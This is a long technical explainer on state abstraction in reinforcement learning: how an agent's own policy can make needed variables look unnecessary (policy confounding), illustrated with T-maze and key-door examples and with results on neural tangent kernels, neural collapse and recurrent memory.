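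The agent can still learn an accurate model. Whatever happened before, the outcome of each step matches, on average, the probabilities of the state the agent is actually in. That weaker property (the errors form what mathematicians call a martingale difference sequence) is enough for Starre and colleagues to bound the error. For a fixed number N of samples of one action in one group, the total error in the estimated probabilities exceeds ε with probability at most:

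2^(number of groups) × e^(−Nε²/8)

With four groups, this requires about 4,600 samples for 95% confidence that the error is at most 0.1, compared with about 1,130 under the usual bound for independent samples from four states.

Starre and colleagues use the result to extend the guarantee of R-MAX, an algorithm that assumes an action gives the maximum reward until the agent has tried it a set number of times. With the extension, the number of steps R-MAX needs depends on the number of groups rather than states, but the guaranteed return falls by an amount that grows with the mismatch within the groups.

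The estimate is accurate about an average, though, and the agent's behaviour determines the weights in that average. The weights make no difference in an exact grouping, because all members of a group have the same probabilities. But suppose a designer wrongly drops the key variable in room B. An agent that always fetches the key first will record a reward of 1 every time it tries the door. R-MAX's count for "use in room B" will reach its limit entirely from visits with the key, so the algorithm will stop treating the action as unknown even though the agent has never tried the door without the key.

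Uneven visits can also cause problems when the agent forms the groups itself. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, a survey by Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), describes a method by Ronald Ortner that merges states with overlapping estimates only if the agent has sampled them about equally often. Ortner gives an example in which the agent can get stuck in a loop of poor actions without this condition.

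### Does grouping offline avoid policy confounding?

Suau and colleagues argue that tabular methods avoid policy confounding, in which the agent's behaviour makes a needed variable look unnecessary. A plain table doesn't group states, and methods that group states usually form the groups before the agent learns a policy, so the policy can't influence them.

The argument is right when the model is complete. In the key task, the good policy never enters room B without the key, but the model still has a row for that state. The algorithm compares that row with the others regardless of how often an agent visits the state.

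Groups formed offline, before a new policy is learned, can still depend on the old policy that generated the data. Suppose someone estimates the model from recordings of an agent that already follows the good policy. The recordings contain three situations: A without the key, A with the key, and B with the key. The model has no row for B without the key, so the algorithm can't compare it with the others. If a program then describes the groups by the shortest rules that fit, one rule will be "in room B", and an agent in room B without the key will be assigned to that group. It will keep trying the door indefinitely without getting through.

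Missing actions can cause the same problem even when the data cover every state. Dean and Givan define a restricted model for a given policy, in which any action the policy wouldn't take leaves the state unchanged. For example, a policy might walk back and forth between the rooms whenever it lacks the key. In its restricted model, "use" does nothing in either room without the key, so the two keyless groups merge. The merged group is correct for evaluating that policy, which earns nothing from either room, but it is a poor basis for finding a better one, because an agent that must choose one action for both rooms either never picks up the key or gets stuck at the door.

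Anyone relying on the offline argument should therefore count how often each state-action pair occurs in the data before refining the groups. The program should treat a pair with no data as unknown and keep it separate from the others until that action has been tried in that state.

The argument doesn't apply to tabular methods that form groups from the agent's experience during learning. An early example, McCallum's 1995 method, begins with few distinctions and adds one when the agent's experience indicates that it would help predict reward. In the key task, such a method would split room B by key only after the agent had tried the door both with and without the key. If the agent records too few failed attempts before it settles into fetching the key first, the split may never happen. A method that only adds distinctions offers some protection because it keeps those it learned during early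 exploration, whereas further training can erase a distinction in a neural network.

The risk of regrouping states during the computation depends on whether the information used to form the groups covers the states and actions that the agent may need later. *An Adaptive State Aggregation Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) repeatedly groups states whose current value estimates are close, but it does this while solving a known model, so its groups don't depend on where an agent happened to go.

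A table with no groups can't wrongly merge states, but it can still fail in states off the agent's usual path. If the agent has never been in room B without the key, both entries for that state still have their initial value, say 0. The choice between "go" and "use" then depends on how the program breaks ties, and a program that always picks the last action on the list would leave the agent at the door forever.

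The ungrouped table recovers faster if the agent keeps learning and breaks ties at random. Trying "go" once takes the agent back to room A, whose value is already positive, and from then on "go" has the higher estimate. In a table that merges the two versions of room B, "use" starts at 3.46. If "go" has an estimate of 2.80 and the step size is 0.1, each failed attempt lowers "use" by only 1%, so the agent fails 21 times before it leaves. Those failures also lower its previously correct estimate for opening the door with the key.

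## Predicting what a value network or policy network will ignore

Each update to a network changes its output for many histories at once, and the sizes of those changes strongly influence which histories end up grouped together.

### How one update spreads

Write f(h) for the network's output on history h, such as a value estimate. The gradient ∇f(h) is a list with one number for each parameter of the network, giving the rate at which the output rises as that parameter rises. When the network trains on h with error δ (the target minus the current output) and step size α, its parameters change by:

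Δθ = αδ ∇f(h)

If the step is small, the output for any other history h′ then changes by about:

Δf(h′) ≈ ∇f(h′) · Δθ = αδ ∇f(h′) · ∇f(h)

The dot denotes the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two gradients. The inner product is large when the same parameters raise both outputs.

This is easy to check with the two-weight function for the T-maze, because the gradient of a linear function is its list of inputs. The gradient is (1, 1) for the green history next to the green goal and (1, 0) for the purple one. The inner product of the green gradient with itself is 2, and with the purple gradient it is 1. With α = 0.25 and δ = 1, the green estimate rises by 0.5 and the purple estimate by 0.25, as before. A table has one parameter per entry, so each entry's gradient has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The gradients of two different entries therefore have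 an inner product of 0, and updating one entry does not change the other.

Researchers call this inner product the neural tangent kernel. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, use it to write one step of Q-learning for all state-action pairs together:

Q_new ≈ Q + αKD(T − Q)

T lists the targets, D holds the frequency of each pair in the training data, and K contains the inner products for every two pairs. If K is diagonal, a pair with no data keeps its initial value. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) notes that this version of the update is ordinary Q-learning, which converges but is impractical when there are many states.

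Achiam and colleagues also prove that a linear function's updates always move towards the correct values if updating one state-action pair changes the values of other pairs little enough. At a discount factor of 0.99, their condition limits the combined effect of all other pairs' updates on each pair to 1/199 of the effect of the pair's own update, with each effect weighted by how often the updated pair appears in the data. They call this extremely restrictive and don't expect ordinary networks to satisfy a condition of this kind. Violating it can start a feedback loop in which updates raise the values of pairs that have no data, those values raise the targets for other pairs, and the resulting increases spread back to the pairs without data.

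Early in training, the inner product mostly reflects how similar two input vectors look. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) gives a formula for extremely wide networks in which the inner product depends only on the angle between the two vectors. For a network with one hidden layer and inputs all coded +1 or −1, the formula implies that if two histories differ in one of ten inputs, 73% of a correction to one also applies to the other. If they differ in one of a hundred, 95% does.

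Sharing 95% slows the network's separation of the two histories but doesn't prevent it. If the network trains equally on both, each step reduces their average error in proportion to 1 + 0.95 and the difference between their errors in proportion to 1 − 0.95. The network therefore learns what the histories have in common 39 times faster than what distinguishes them. A short training run can leave them grouped even though longer training on the same data would separate them.

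St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that the inner products between gradients in such a wide network stay constant even as the batches of training data change. Earlier analyses had usually assumed a single fixed dataset. The order of the batches still affects the final outputs. In networks of ordinary size, the gradients change during training, so an estimate of what two histories share stays accurate only for a while.

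The same arithmetic applies to policy networks. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses the term "churn" for changes in a network's output at states outside the current batch, and expresses both value churn and policy churn in terms of these gradient products.

Sharing is not in itself a defect. In *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022) measure how much knowing one state's value reveals about the others, and describe a tension between representations that generalise well and those that can approximate the value function closely.

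### Unrelated, constant and linked inputs

Suau and colleagues write that networks learn to ignore variables that seem unnecessary for estimating values and choosing actions. What happens to such a variable depends on why it seems unnecessary. A linear function is enough to show the differences, because each update adds αδx to the weight of an input x.

**An unrelated input.** In the key task, suppose the agent has the key and uses the door, which always pays 1. Code a red lamp as +1 and a blue one as −1, with both equally common, and let the value be b + w × lamp. The average push on w is then:

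E[δ × lamp] = E[(1 − b − w × lamp) × lamp] = −w

Training therefore moves w to zero from either side, so the function's output no longer depends on the lamp. This is justified because the data contain both colours. If the rewards are noisy, w ends up slightly away from zero, typically by about 0.1 with 100 samples and noise of standard deviation 1.

Now suppose the lamp is broken throughout training, so its input is always 0 (0 means off and 1 means on). Each update to w is proportional to δ × 0, so w stays at its random initial setting. If w started at 0.3, switching the lamp on after training would raise the value estimate by 0.3, although no experience supports the change.

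If the lamp is instead stuck on, training can't separate the effect of its weight from that of the constant b, and both rise from zero to 0.5. Switching the lamp off would then halve the predicted value of opening the door. In both versions, the lamp's effect depends on the starting weights and the coding because the training data left it undetermined, so the network hasn't learned to ignore the lamp.

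**Linked inputs.** Two inputs can also change together throughout the data, which often happens because of the agent's own behaviour. Suppose an agent only ever stands at the door with the key. Let the value be

q = w₁ × location + w₂ × key

with both inputs equal to 1 at the door and both weights starting at zero. The reward is 1. Each step adds the same amount to both weights, so they stop at 0.5 each, where the prediction is exactly right. If the agent then arrives without the key, the function values the door at 0.5. The correct value of using it is 0.

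If we code the location as 2 instead of 1, each step adds twice as much to the location's weight as to the key's, so the weights stop at 0.4 and 0.2. The prediction on the training data is still 1, since 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1, but the value of the door without the key is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

| Location coded as | Key coded as | Final weights (location, key) | Value of the door without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
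| 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2 |

If the location has size a and the key has size b, the false value is a²/(a² + b²). The numerator is the inner product of the door without the key and the door with it, and the denominator is the inner product of the door with the key and itself. The ratio is the share of each correction that spreads from the history the agent has seen to the one it hasn't.

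The number of inputs matters in the same way as their size. If fifty pixels reveal the agent's location and two reveal the key, all equally bright, the false value is 50/52, or about 0.96. The starting weights also matter. If two weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, training raises both by 0.4 and stops at 0.7 and 0.3. Two training runs that differ only in their random seeds can therefore produce quite different values for the keyless door while making identical predictions on every history in the data.

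Depth can make the imbalance worse. If we replace each weight with a product of two weights, as in a simple two-layer network, and start all four at 0.1, each product grows faster the larger it already is. With the location coded as 2 and very small steps, the products end at about 0.47 for the location and 0.07 for the key, which raises the false value from 0.8 to 0.93.

### How a few counterexamples help, and how the distinction fades

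Adding failed attempts without the key to the data resolves the ambiguity, because only a weight of 0 on the location and 1 on the key then fits every sample. But training can be slow to reach those weights. Suppose 1% of the samples are failed attempts and both inputs are coded as 1. The function fits the successful samples almost at once, with weights near 0.5, and then has to shift weight from the location to the key. This second stage is about 400 times slower than the first because only the failed attempts drive it. A designer who sees the training error level off might reasonably stop training long before the shift is complete.

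Once the weights have reached 0 and 1, the successful samples produce no error, so they alone don't change the weights. Weight decay, a common training penalty that shrinks every weight a little at each step, does. Of the pairs of weights that predict 1 at the door, 0.5 and 0.5 has the smallest sum of squares, so if the failed attempts disappear from the data, the penalty slowly pulls the weights back towards that pair. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0001, the gap between the weights halves about every 69,000 steps. After the first halving, the predicted value of the door without the key is about 0.25 again.

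Suau and colleagues suggest that once an agent has committed to a policy, it can lose what it learned about why a variable matters. Weight decay is one way this can happen, even if every prediction the agent makes in training is correct.

### Equal values and equal actions

The last layer of a typical network computes each output as a weighted sum of internal features. Which inputs the network must distinguish depends on what those outputs are.

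A value network with one output has to give histories of equal value the same weighted sum of features. Their features can still differ in other ways, but the task doesn't require them to. A policy network turns its outputs into action probabilities, and training moves a history's features towards the weights of whichever action did better than expected. The features of histories with the same best action therefore move in the same direction, even if the histories' values differ.

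These tendencies resemble two of the five types of grouping that Li, Walsh and Littman listed. A DQN network has an output for every action, so a perfectly trained one groups histories only if all their action values match. This is the φ_Q* type, which is safe for choosing actions. Algorithms such as PPO instead train a policy network, the actor, alongside a critic that estimates one number per history, the value of following the current policy. Histories with the same value may need different actions, so the critic's grouping is not one of the five types.

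*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an assembly line. The agent accepts or rejects one part at a time, earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake, and ends the episode early if it accepts a defective part. An agent that always decides correctly earns the same reward for good and defective parts, so the value of its situation depends only on how many parts are left, and the critic can group a good part with a defective one. An actor limited to the critic's groups can't tell which parts to accept. Its best policy is to reject everything, which keeps the episode going. The ideal actor needs only two groups, "accept" and "reject", and can ignore the number of parts left.

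To see whether trained networks behave this way, Garcin and colleagues compared agents whose actor and critic share their features with agents in which each has its own. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with many generated levels, and estimated how much information the features carried about several quantities. These are the changes for PPO when the two networks no longer shared features:

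| Information in the features | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action links two consecutive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Three of the four rows fit the assembly-line argument. The actor's features carried more information about actions and less about levels, while the critic's carried more about levels and about how states follow one another. The same pattern appeared in two related algorithms. Agents with separate features also outperformed shared-feature agents with four times as many parameters, which suggests that the two groupings compete for capacity.

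The 37% rise in the actor's value information is odd, since an actor on its own has little use for it. Garcin and colleagues traced the rise to the data the agent collected. The critic's estimates influence the actor's updates, and the resulting policy visited states whose observations revealed more about value. The actor's features still captured about the same fraction of the available information. So even with fully separate networks, the critic can affect what the actor's features distinguish by changing where the agent goes.

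Neither network's features became Markov, and Garcin and colleagues found no significant correlation between an agent's performance and how close its features came to being Markov. However, they measured performance by the return an agent earned while following its own policy, when a missing distinction is least likely to show.

In the T-maze, neither objective does much to preserve the signal. Midway along the direct routes, a green history and a purple history at the same step are equally far from their goals, so they have the same value, and the best action in both is to move right. At those cells, a value network and a policy network can both ignore the colour without doing worse in training.

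### Clustering in the last layer

A network that merges histories could in principle give them equal outputs while their features stay scattered. Three groups of researchers measured the features directly, building on neural collapse, a pattern others found in image classifiers in 2020. Late in a classifier's training, the last-layer features of all images in a class gather around one point, and the points for different classes spread out at equal angles.

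Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitate Optimal Policy*, looked for the same pattern in policy networks, with actions in place of classes, and called it action collapse. They found it in a small grid world that they had built so that the agent explores every state, each action is best in equally many states, and all states are equally common in the data. States with the same best action ended up with nearly identical features. With four actions, the ideal angle between any two clusters of features is about 109 degrees.

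They also found the pattern in a car-racing game, but not in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. They attribute its absence there to limited exploration and unbalanced data. In most practical agents, then, training tends to group histories by best action but may not finish doing so, and an agent's features may well differ between histories in which it takes the same action.

To remedy this, Zhou and colleagues fix the last layer's weights at the ideal angles and train only the rest of the network. They prove that action collapse is then optimal even with unbalanced data, but the proof assumes each state's features can take any value, so it doesn't account for sharing between similar inputs. The method improved returns across more than ten environments. It is also designed to push the network towards grouping by best action, the coarsest of the five types.

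In *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, Qi, Yin and Yang (2024) studied networks that learn from images to imitate an expert. In Lunar Lander, a game with four actions, the image features clustered by the expert's action. All three measures of clustering approached zero, their ideal value, by the end of training.

Qi and colleagues then turned to a task without discrete actions, sliding a T-shaped block into a target position with a pusher. The training data were 55,480 samples from 500 human demonstrations. Grouping the samples by where the target lay relative to the block revealed clusters, but grouping them by similar pusher movements did not. They used eight classes, one for each combination of left or right, up or down, and clockwise or anticlockwise. The pattern also held, somewhat more weakly, with 64 and 216 classes. This suggests that the features vary fairly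 smoothly with relative position and that the eight classes are a convenient way to divide them up.

When demonstrations were scarce, the clusters were weaker and the policies performed worse. Pretraining the image network to form the clusters, then training the whole system together, improved test performance by 10% to 35%. The clusters in this experiment matched what the task needed because the researchers had worked out the right variables themselves.

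*The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence for networks that predict numbers, as value networks do. It covers networks trained on six datasets of 1,000 to 600,000 samples: three of robot movements, two versions of a driving dataset and one of ages estimated from photographs. In all six, the last-layer features collapsed until they varied in only as many directions as there were numbers to predict. With one number, they collapsed onto a line.

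When Andriopoulos and colleagues set weight decay to zero, there was no collapse, but a small amount was enough to cause it. This fits the key example, where the data fixed the total of the two weights and weight decay determined how that total was divided. Without weight decay, features that don't affect the prediction can persist indefinitely.

If a critic behaves the same way, its last layer would arrange histories along a line in order of value and discard everything else. This is an extrapolation, because the networks trained on the robot and driving datasets learned to imitate actions rather than predict values, and their targets never changed. A value network's targets shift throughout training as its own estimates and the agent's policy change.

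### Loss of feature rank

Earlier work on value networks examined those shifting targets. The feature rank of a network is the number of independent directions in which its last-layer features vary across a set of states. If the rank is low, the last layer can express few functions. Suppose three histories have features at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The last layer can give them the values 0, 1 and 2, or 5, 4 and 3, but it can't give them 0, 1 and 0. If the reward changes so that 0, 1 and 0 are the right values, the earlier layers have to learn to separate the histories again.

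Lyle found in 2022 that networks trained by deep reinforcement learning gradually lose the ability to fit new targets, and called this capacity loss. The thesis tracked feature rank alongside performance in Atari games and proposed a penalty that keeps features from degenerating. In a separate test, in which networks had to fit a series of different targets for images of handwritten digits, small networks with ReLU units lost the most. (A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative.)

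Later results make a low rank harder to interpret. In Andriopoulos and colleagues' experiments, the features of networks with one target fell to a single direction while their test error decreased. In Zhou and colleagues' ideal grid, the average features for the four actions spanned only three directions in a policy that had learned the task. A low rank can therefore mean that a network has finished sorting histories for its current task. It becomes a problem when the task changes, or when the sorting relied on variables that only happened to be correlated. The rank alone doesn't show which variables a network ignores, such as the lamp or the key.

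### What different kinds of memory can lose

How a network stores past observations determines whether it can still recover a distinction it has stopped using. Three designs are common. A frame stack feeds the last few observations into the network together. A recurrent network keeps a memory m, which it updates at every step from its previous value and the new observation. A transformer uses attention, which lets it look up any earlier observation within a window at each step.

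| Design | When a past fact is lost for good | When the network can ignore a fact it still has |
|---|---|---|
| Frame stack | It leaves the stack | Whenever the stack contains it |
| Recurrent network | The memory becomes the same with and without it | Whenever the memory contains it |
| Transformer | It leaves the attention window | Whenever the window contains it |

The recurrent case follows from the update rule:

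mₜ = g(mₜ₋₁, oₜ)

If two histories lead to the same memory and are followed by the same observations, their memories stay the same. Only a new observation that reveals the lost fact can separate them. A recurrent agent in the maze might drop the signal from its memory on the upper path, where its location reveals the colour. If it then slips on the ice, nothing it sees afterwards will reveal the colour. A frame stack or a transformer would still have the signal among its inputs until the signal falls outside its window.

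A network may not use a signal even when it is available. Suau and colleagues gave their maze agents a stack of observations, but the features learned by the PPO agents still ignored variables that the task needs. Further training can correct this in a network with a window by changing how it reads its inputs, but in a recurrent network it has to change how the network updates its memory several steps before the error appears.

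Memories also fade gradually. In a linear recurrent unit (LRU), each component of the memory shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. With a factor of 0.99, a signal keeps 37% of its size after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. The rule for linked inputs suggests that this fading makes the network rely more on what the agent can see now. If a remembered key has size 0.37 and the current location has size 1, the false value of the door without the key is 1/(1 + 0.37²), or about 0.88, compared with 0.5 for a key the agent can still see. Later layers can learn to amplify the faint signal, but training on data in which the key and the location always agree does little to teach them this.

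### Whether the recurrence needs training

If training can erase facts from a recurrent memory, one alternative is to leave the memory untrained. Wang, He and Jin (2026, *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*) froze the recurrent part of a network at random weights and trained only the layers around it. They tested the LRU and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), whose learned gates control how much of the old memory it replaces.

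The MemoryChain test resembles the T-maze without the walls. The agent sees a single bit at the start, then a series of zeros, and has to report the bit at the end. The trained LRU succeeded every time at delays of up to 512 steps, the frozen LRU at up to 256, and both the trained and frozen GRUs at up to 128.

The other tests hid part of the state in puzzles, balancing tasks, simulated robots and games that the agent sees as images. Scores are comparable only within a row:

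| Tasks | LRU trained | LRU frozen | GRU trained | GRU frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 puzzle and balancing settings | 0.458 | 0.464 | about 0.435 | 0.386 |
| 7 robot-control settings | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| 4 image-based games | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

Freezing the GRU lowered its score by 5% to 11%. Freezing the LRU lowered its score by 5% on the robot tasks and did not lower it elsewhere. For the LRU, training the layer after each recurrent unit mattered more than training the unit itself. When Wang and colleagues froze that layer too, the LRU's score on the first set of tasks fell from 0.464 to 0.392.

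These results make it less likely that ordinary agents depend on a carefully learned memory, but they don't cover every kind of task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their set of benchmarks is limited, and they cite earlier work in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at counting.

A frozen memory should also have an advantage that the experiments did not test. Its weights don't depend on the agent's policy, so training can't make it drop the signal on the upper path. The signal fades at the same rate whether or not it seems useful. The trained layers that read the memory can still ignore the signal, but it stays available for them to learn to use again, much as it would in a window.

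### Do memories become belief states?

The traditional view is that a recurrent memory should approximate a belief state, a summary that predicts the future as well as the full history does. In a partially observable task, the belief state is the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has seen and done. An agent that chooses actions from the belief state can do as well as one that uses the full history.

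Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that a controller doesn't need to remember its full belief about the state. In the continuous control problems they study, the best action depends on how the optimal value would change if the state shifted slightly in each direction. A memory that tracks this value gradient could discard the rest of the belief.

The experiment testing this idea used a system that oscillates unless the agent stabilises it, with one variable hidden from the agent. It used 500 calculated optimal trajectories to check how well a linear formula could recover the value gradient from the memories of trained agents, with 1 as a perfect score. The true state scored 0.870, so a memory has to score higher to show that it holds the gradient more directly than the state does.

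After training on reward alone, only S6, a newer design, clearly exceeded its benchmark, scoring 0.909. The GRU scored 0.870, the LRU 0.865, and the LSTM, which is gated like the GRU, only 0.727. The state itself could be recovered from the same memories with scores between 0.81 and 0.96. The older view therefore holds up fairly well for this task, since reward alone produced memories that mostly resembled estimates of the state. Adding a training loss that encourages tracking the value gradient raised the scores, most of all for the LSTM and GRU.

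Leeftink and colleagues also compared memory designs on two simulated humanoid robots. A network given the last eight observations did better than published results for networks given only the current one. On one robot, the Unitree H1, it still did worse than the recurrent agents.

Transformers have less need to form belief states, because they can look up past observations directly. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that training a transformer to predict the next item in a sequence doesn't push it to summarise the past at every step. It may predict well by looking up different earlier items each time, without any single internal state that holds all the information needed for the next prediction.

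Teoh and colleagues add a second prediction task: the model must predict its own next internal state from its current one and the next item. If it makes both predictions perfectly, its internal state must be a belief state, which contains everything needed to predict the rest of the sequence. This follows because the current state gives the probabilities of the next item, that item and the current state together give the next state, and these two steps can be repeated to the end of the sequence. Teoh and colleagues report more compact internal states and better results in planning, reasoning and language modelling than with ordinary training. Real models make both predictions imperfectly, so the guarantee is only approximate.

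A belief state in this sense can be both too detailed and not detailed enough. It has to keep anything that helps predict future observations, even if it doesn't affect reward. If the lamp in the key task alternated between red and blue, a belief state would have to track the colour, although no good policy needs the colour.

A belief state can also omit something the agent needs, because the definition only concerns sequences that occur in the data. Suppose every training sequence comes from an agent that takes the direct routes through the T-maze. After the first move, the current location reveals the colour, so it predicts the rest of each sequence as well as the full history does. A memory that holds only the location is then a valid belief state for those data, but an agent on the ice can't use it to work out which goal to enter.

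## Checking whether the agent's own policy hides a variable it needs

In the T-maze, remembering only the location is enough for an agent that always takes the direct routes, but not for one that wanders. Before dropping a variable, a designer therefore has to check whether it is unnecessary for the task in general or only under a particular policy.

### Representations that fit one policy

A Markov representation predicts rewards and next groups for every possible history and every action. A policy-specific Markov representation, which Suau and colleagues call π-Markov, needs to do so only for the histories that the policy π visits and the actions that π takes there. It is π-minimal if dropping any variable would break these weaker conditions.

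If a policy keeps the agent in its starting cell, the location never changes and the reward is the same at every step, so the π-minimal representation contains no variables.

Suau and colleagues prove that any minimal representation can be reduced to a π-Markov one that uses the same variables or fewer. The minimal representation meets the required conditions for all histories, so it also meets them for the ones that π visits. If a policy stops taking some actions, it may no longer reach some histories, which leaves fewer conditions to meet. As training narrows the range of actions an agent takes, the agent can therefore need fewer variables to predict its own experience, even though the task hasn't changed.

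This can happen to useless policies like staying put, but it matters because good policies are especially prone to it. They make later states depend heavily on earlier choices, and the states they visit contain a lot of redundant information.

### Seeing a value and setting it

Suau and colleagues define policy confounding with the do-operator, a tool from causal inference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that do(X = x) means setting X to x from outside, which cuts X off from whatever normally determines it and leaves everything else as it was.

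*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of the difference. A car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In recordings of the driver, the light is an excellent predictor of braking, but switching it on by hand would not make the driver brake more often.

A representation Φ is confounded by a policy π if, for some history h, next history h′ and action a, at least one of these holds:

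R^π(Φ(h), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(h)), a)

Pr^π(Φ(h′) | Φ(h), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(h′) | do(Φ(h)), a)

The left sides cover only the histories in the group that π visits, while the right sides cover every history in the group. Suppose Φ keeps only the agent's location in the maze. Under the best policy, the reward for arriving at the green goal is +1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If someone placed the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward could be +1 or −1.

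Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, a sequel to the original paper, notes that only a Markov representation satisfies the definition's two equalities in general. A representation that fails them can also predict badly on the agent's usual paths, but then the training error stays high and someone is likely to notice. A representation that is π-Markov but not Markov is more dangerous, because it makes no mistakes on the data that the agent collects.

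### Where the signal goes in the T-maze

If the agent moves at random, the signal doesn't affect where the agent ends up, so predicting the reward at the eighth step requires both the signal and the location.

Under the best policy, the signal determines the first move, which determines the next location, and so on to the goal. After the first move, the location alone is enough to predict the reward and the next location and to choose the next move, so the agent needs the signal only in the starting cell.

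The policy, not the maze, links the colour to the upper path, because the agent's response to the signal affects every location it visits afterwards.

Not every optimal policy hides the signal. The maze has other routes of the same length, and Suau and colleagues point out that the agent can ignore the signal only if its green and purple routes don't overlap. If both routes shared a corridor and split near the end, the agent's location wouldn't reveal the colour until the split, and the agent would have to remember it until then. Two agents with identical returns can therefore differ in whether their behaviour hides the signal, depending on which of the equally short routes each one takes.

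The problem can also arise when the agent doesn't need memory. In Diversion, another of Suau and colleagues' environments, the agent always sees its row and column. Its best route stays in the top row, so the column alone predicts everything on that route. The row matters only when something forces the agent into the bottom row. This hidden variable, like the broken lamp in the key task, never changes on the agent's path, whereas the maze signal changes but always agrees with the location.

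### Why fewer variables imply confounding

Suau and colleagues' main theorem connects the two ideas. If a π-Markov representation uses only some of the variables in a minimal representation, then the policy confounds it. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the smaller representation is not confounded. Its predictions are then the same whether one observes its variables or sets them.
2. Setting the variables covers every history in each group, including those that the policy never visits. The predictions are therefore right for all of them.
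3. That makes the smaller representation Markov for the whole task.
4. A minimal representation stops being Markov when it loses any variable, so step 3 can't be true.

The theorem lets a designer detect confounding by comparing two lists: the variables the task requires, found with the pen-and-paper procedure, and the variables that suffice on the trained agent's usual paths. The policy hides any variable that is on the first list but not the second. However, the theorem concerns which representations would suffice, and a network may keep using the signal even when the location is enough.

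### A clock in place of a location

A policy can also make an irrelevant variable sufficient. Suau and colleagues illustrate this with a grid they call "watch the time". The agent has to get from a fixed start to a goal that gives a reward of +1, while avoiding pink cells that each give -0.1. It sees its location and the number of steps so far.

When the agent moves at random, its location is hard to infer from the step count, so predicting the reward requires knowing the location. When the agent follows a fixed best route with no randomness, it is always in the same cell at a given step. The step count is then enough to predict every reward and transition, and to choose every move.

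The clock is superfluous for the task because it appears in no minimal representation, yet on its own it is a π-minimal representation. This example proves Suau and colleagues' second proposition, that a π-minimal representation can contain superfluous variables. Someone who checks a network only for missing variables might see that it has dropped the location but not realise that the clock has replaced it.

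Such an agent fails if something holds it back for one turn, because every later move then comes one cell too early. Randomness during training quickly weakens the shortcut. If one move in ten fails, the chance that ten moves in a row succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Suau and colleagues connect this to earlier findings in larger environments. Machado and colleagues reported in 2018 that agents could score well on deterministic Atari games by memorising sequences of actions. Song and colleagues found in 2020 that agents used timers and background clouds as cues to their progress. Both cues work because the agent reaches the same point at the same time in every episode.

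### How quickly the reason to keep a variable disappears

Most trained networks never reach the exact situation these definitions describe, because a policy network usually gives every action some probability above zero, so every history remains possible. The practical question is how rare the informative histories become.

Suppose that a fraction p of the agent's arrivals at the green goal follow a purple signal. Ignoring the step cost, the reward is +1 with probability 1 − p and −1 with probability p. A network that ignores the signal has to give all these arrivals the same value, and the best choice is the average:

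(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

The squared reward is always 1, so the average squared error is:

1 − (1 − 2p)² = 4p(1 − p)

A value network that uses the signal can reduce this error to zero, so keeping the signal at this cell can lower the error by at most 4p(1 − p).

| Share of purple arrivals, p | Best single estimate | Average squared error | Error after a green signal | Error after a purple signal |
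|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 1.998 |

As p falls, the error after a purple signal grows towards 2, but the average error shrinks towards zero, so anyone who watches only the average will see steady improvement.

The average reward lost also falls as p falls. Entering the green goal after a purple signal yields 0.6 less reward than turning back. Averaged over all arrivals, this loss is 0.3 at p = 0.5 but only 0.006 at p = 0.01. The training pressure to keep the signal is therefore as weak for a policy network as for a value network.

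If the two rewards differ by g instead of 2, the error is g²p(1 − p). Suau calculated the corresponding probabilities for Key2Door, a corridor in which the agent has to fetch a key from one end before opening a door at the other. Reaching the door pays 1 with the key and 0 without it. The agent starts near the key, and the table shows how often it is in the last cell without the key as its policy improves:

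| Chance of taking the best action | Share of visits without the key | Squared error from ignoring the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.069 | 0.064 |
| 0.7 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | about 0 | about 0 |

Even an agent that moves at random has the key on 83% of its visits to the last cell. The layout and the starting position create much of this correlation between being in the last cell and having the key before the agent learns anything. As the policy improves, it removes nearly all the exceptions.

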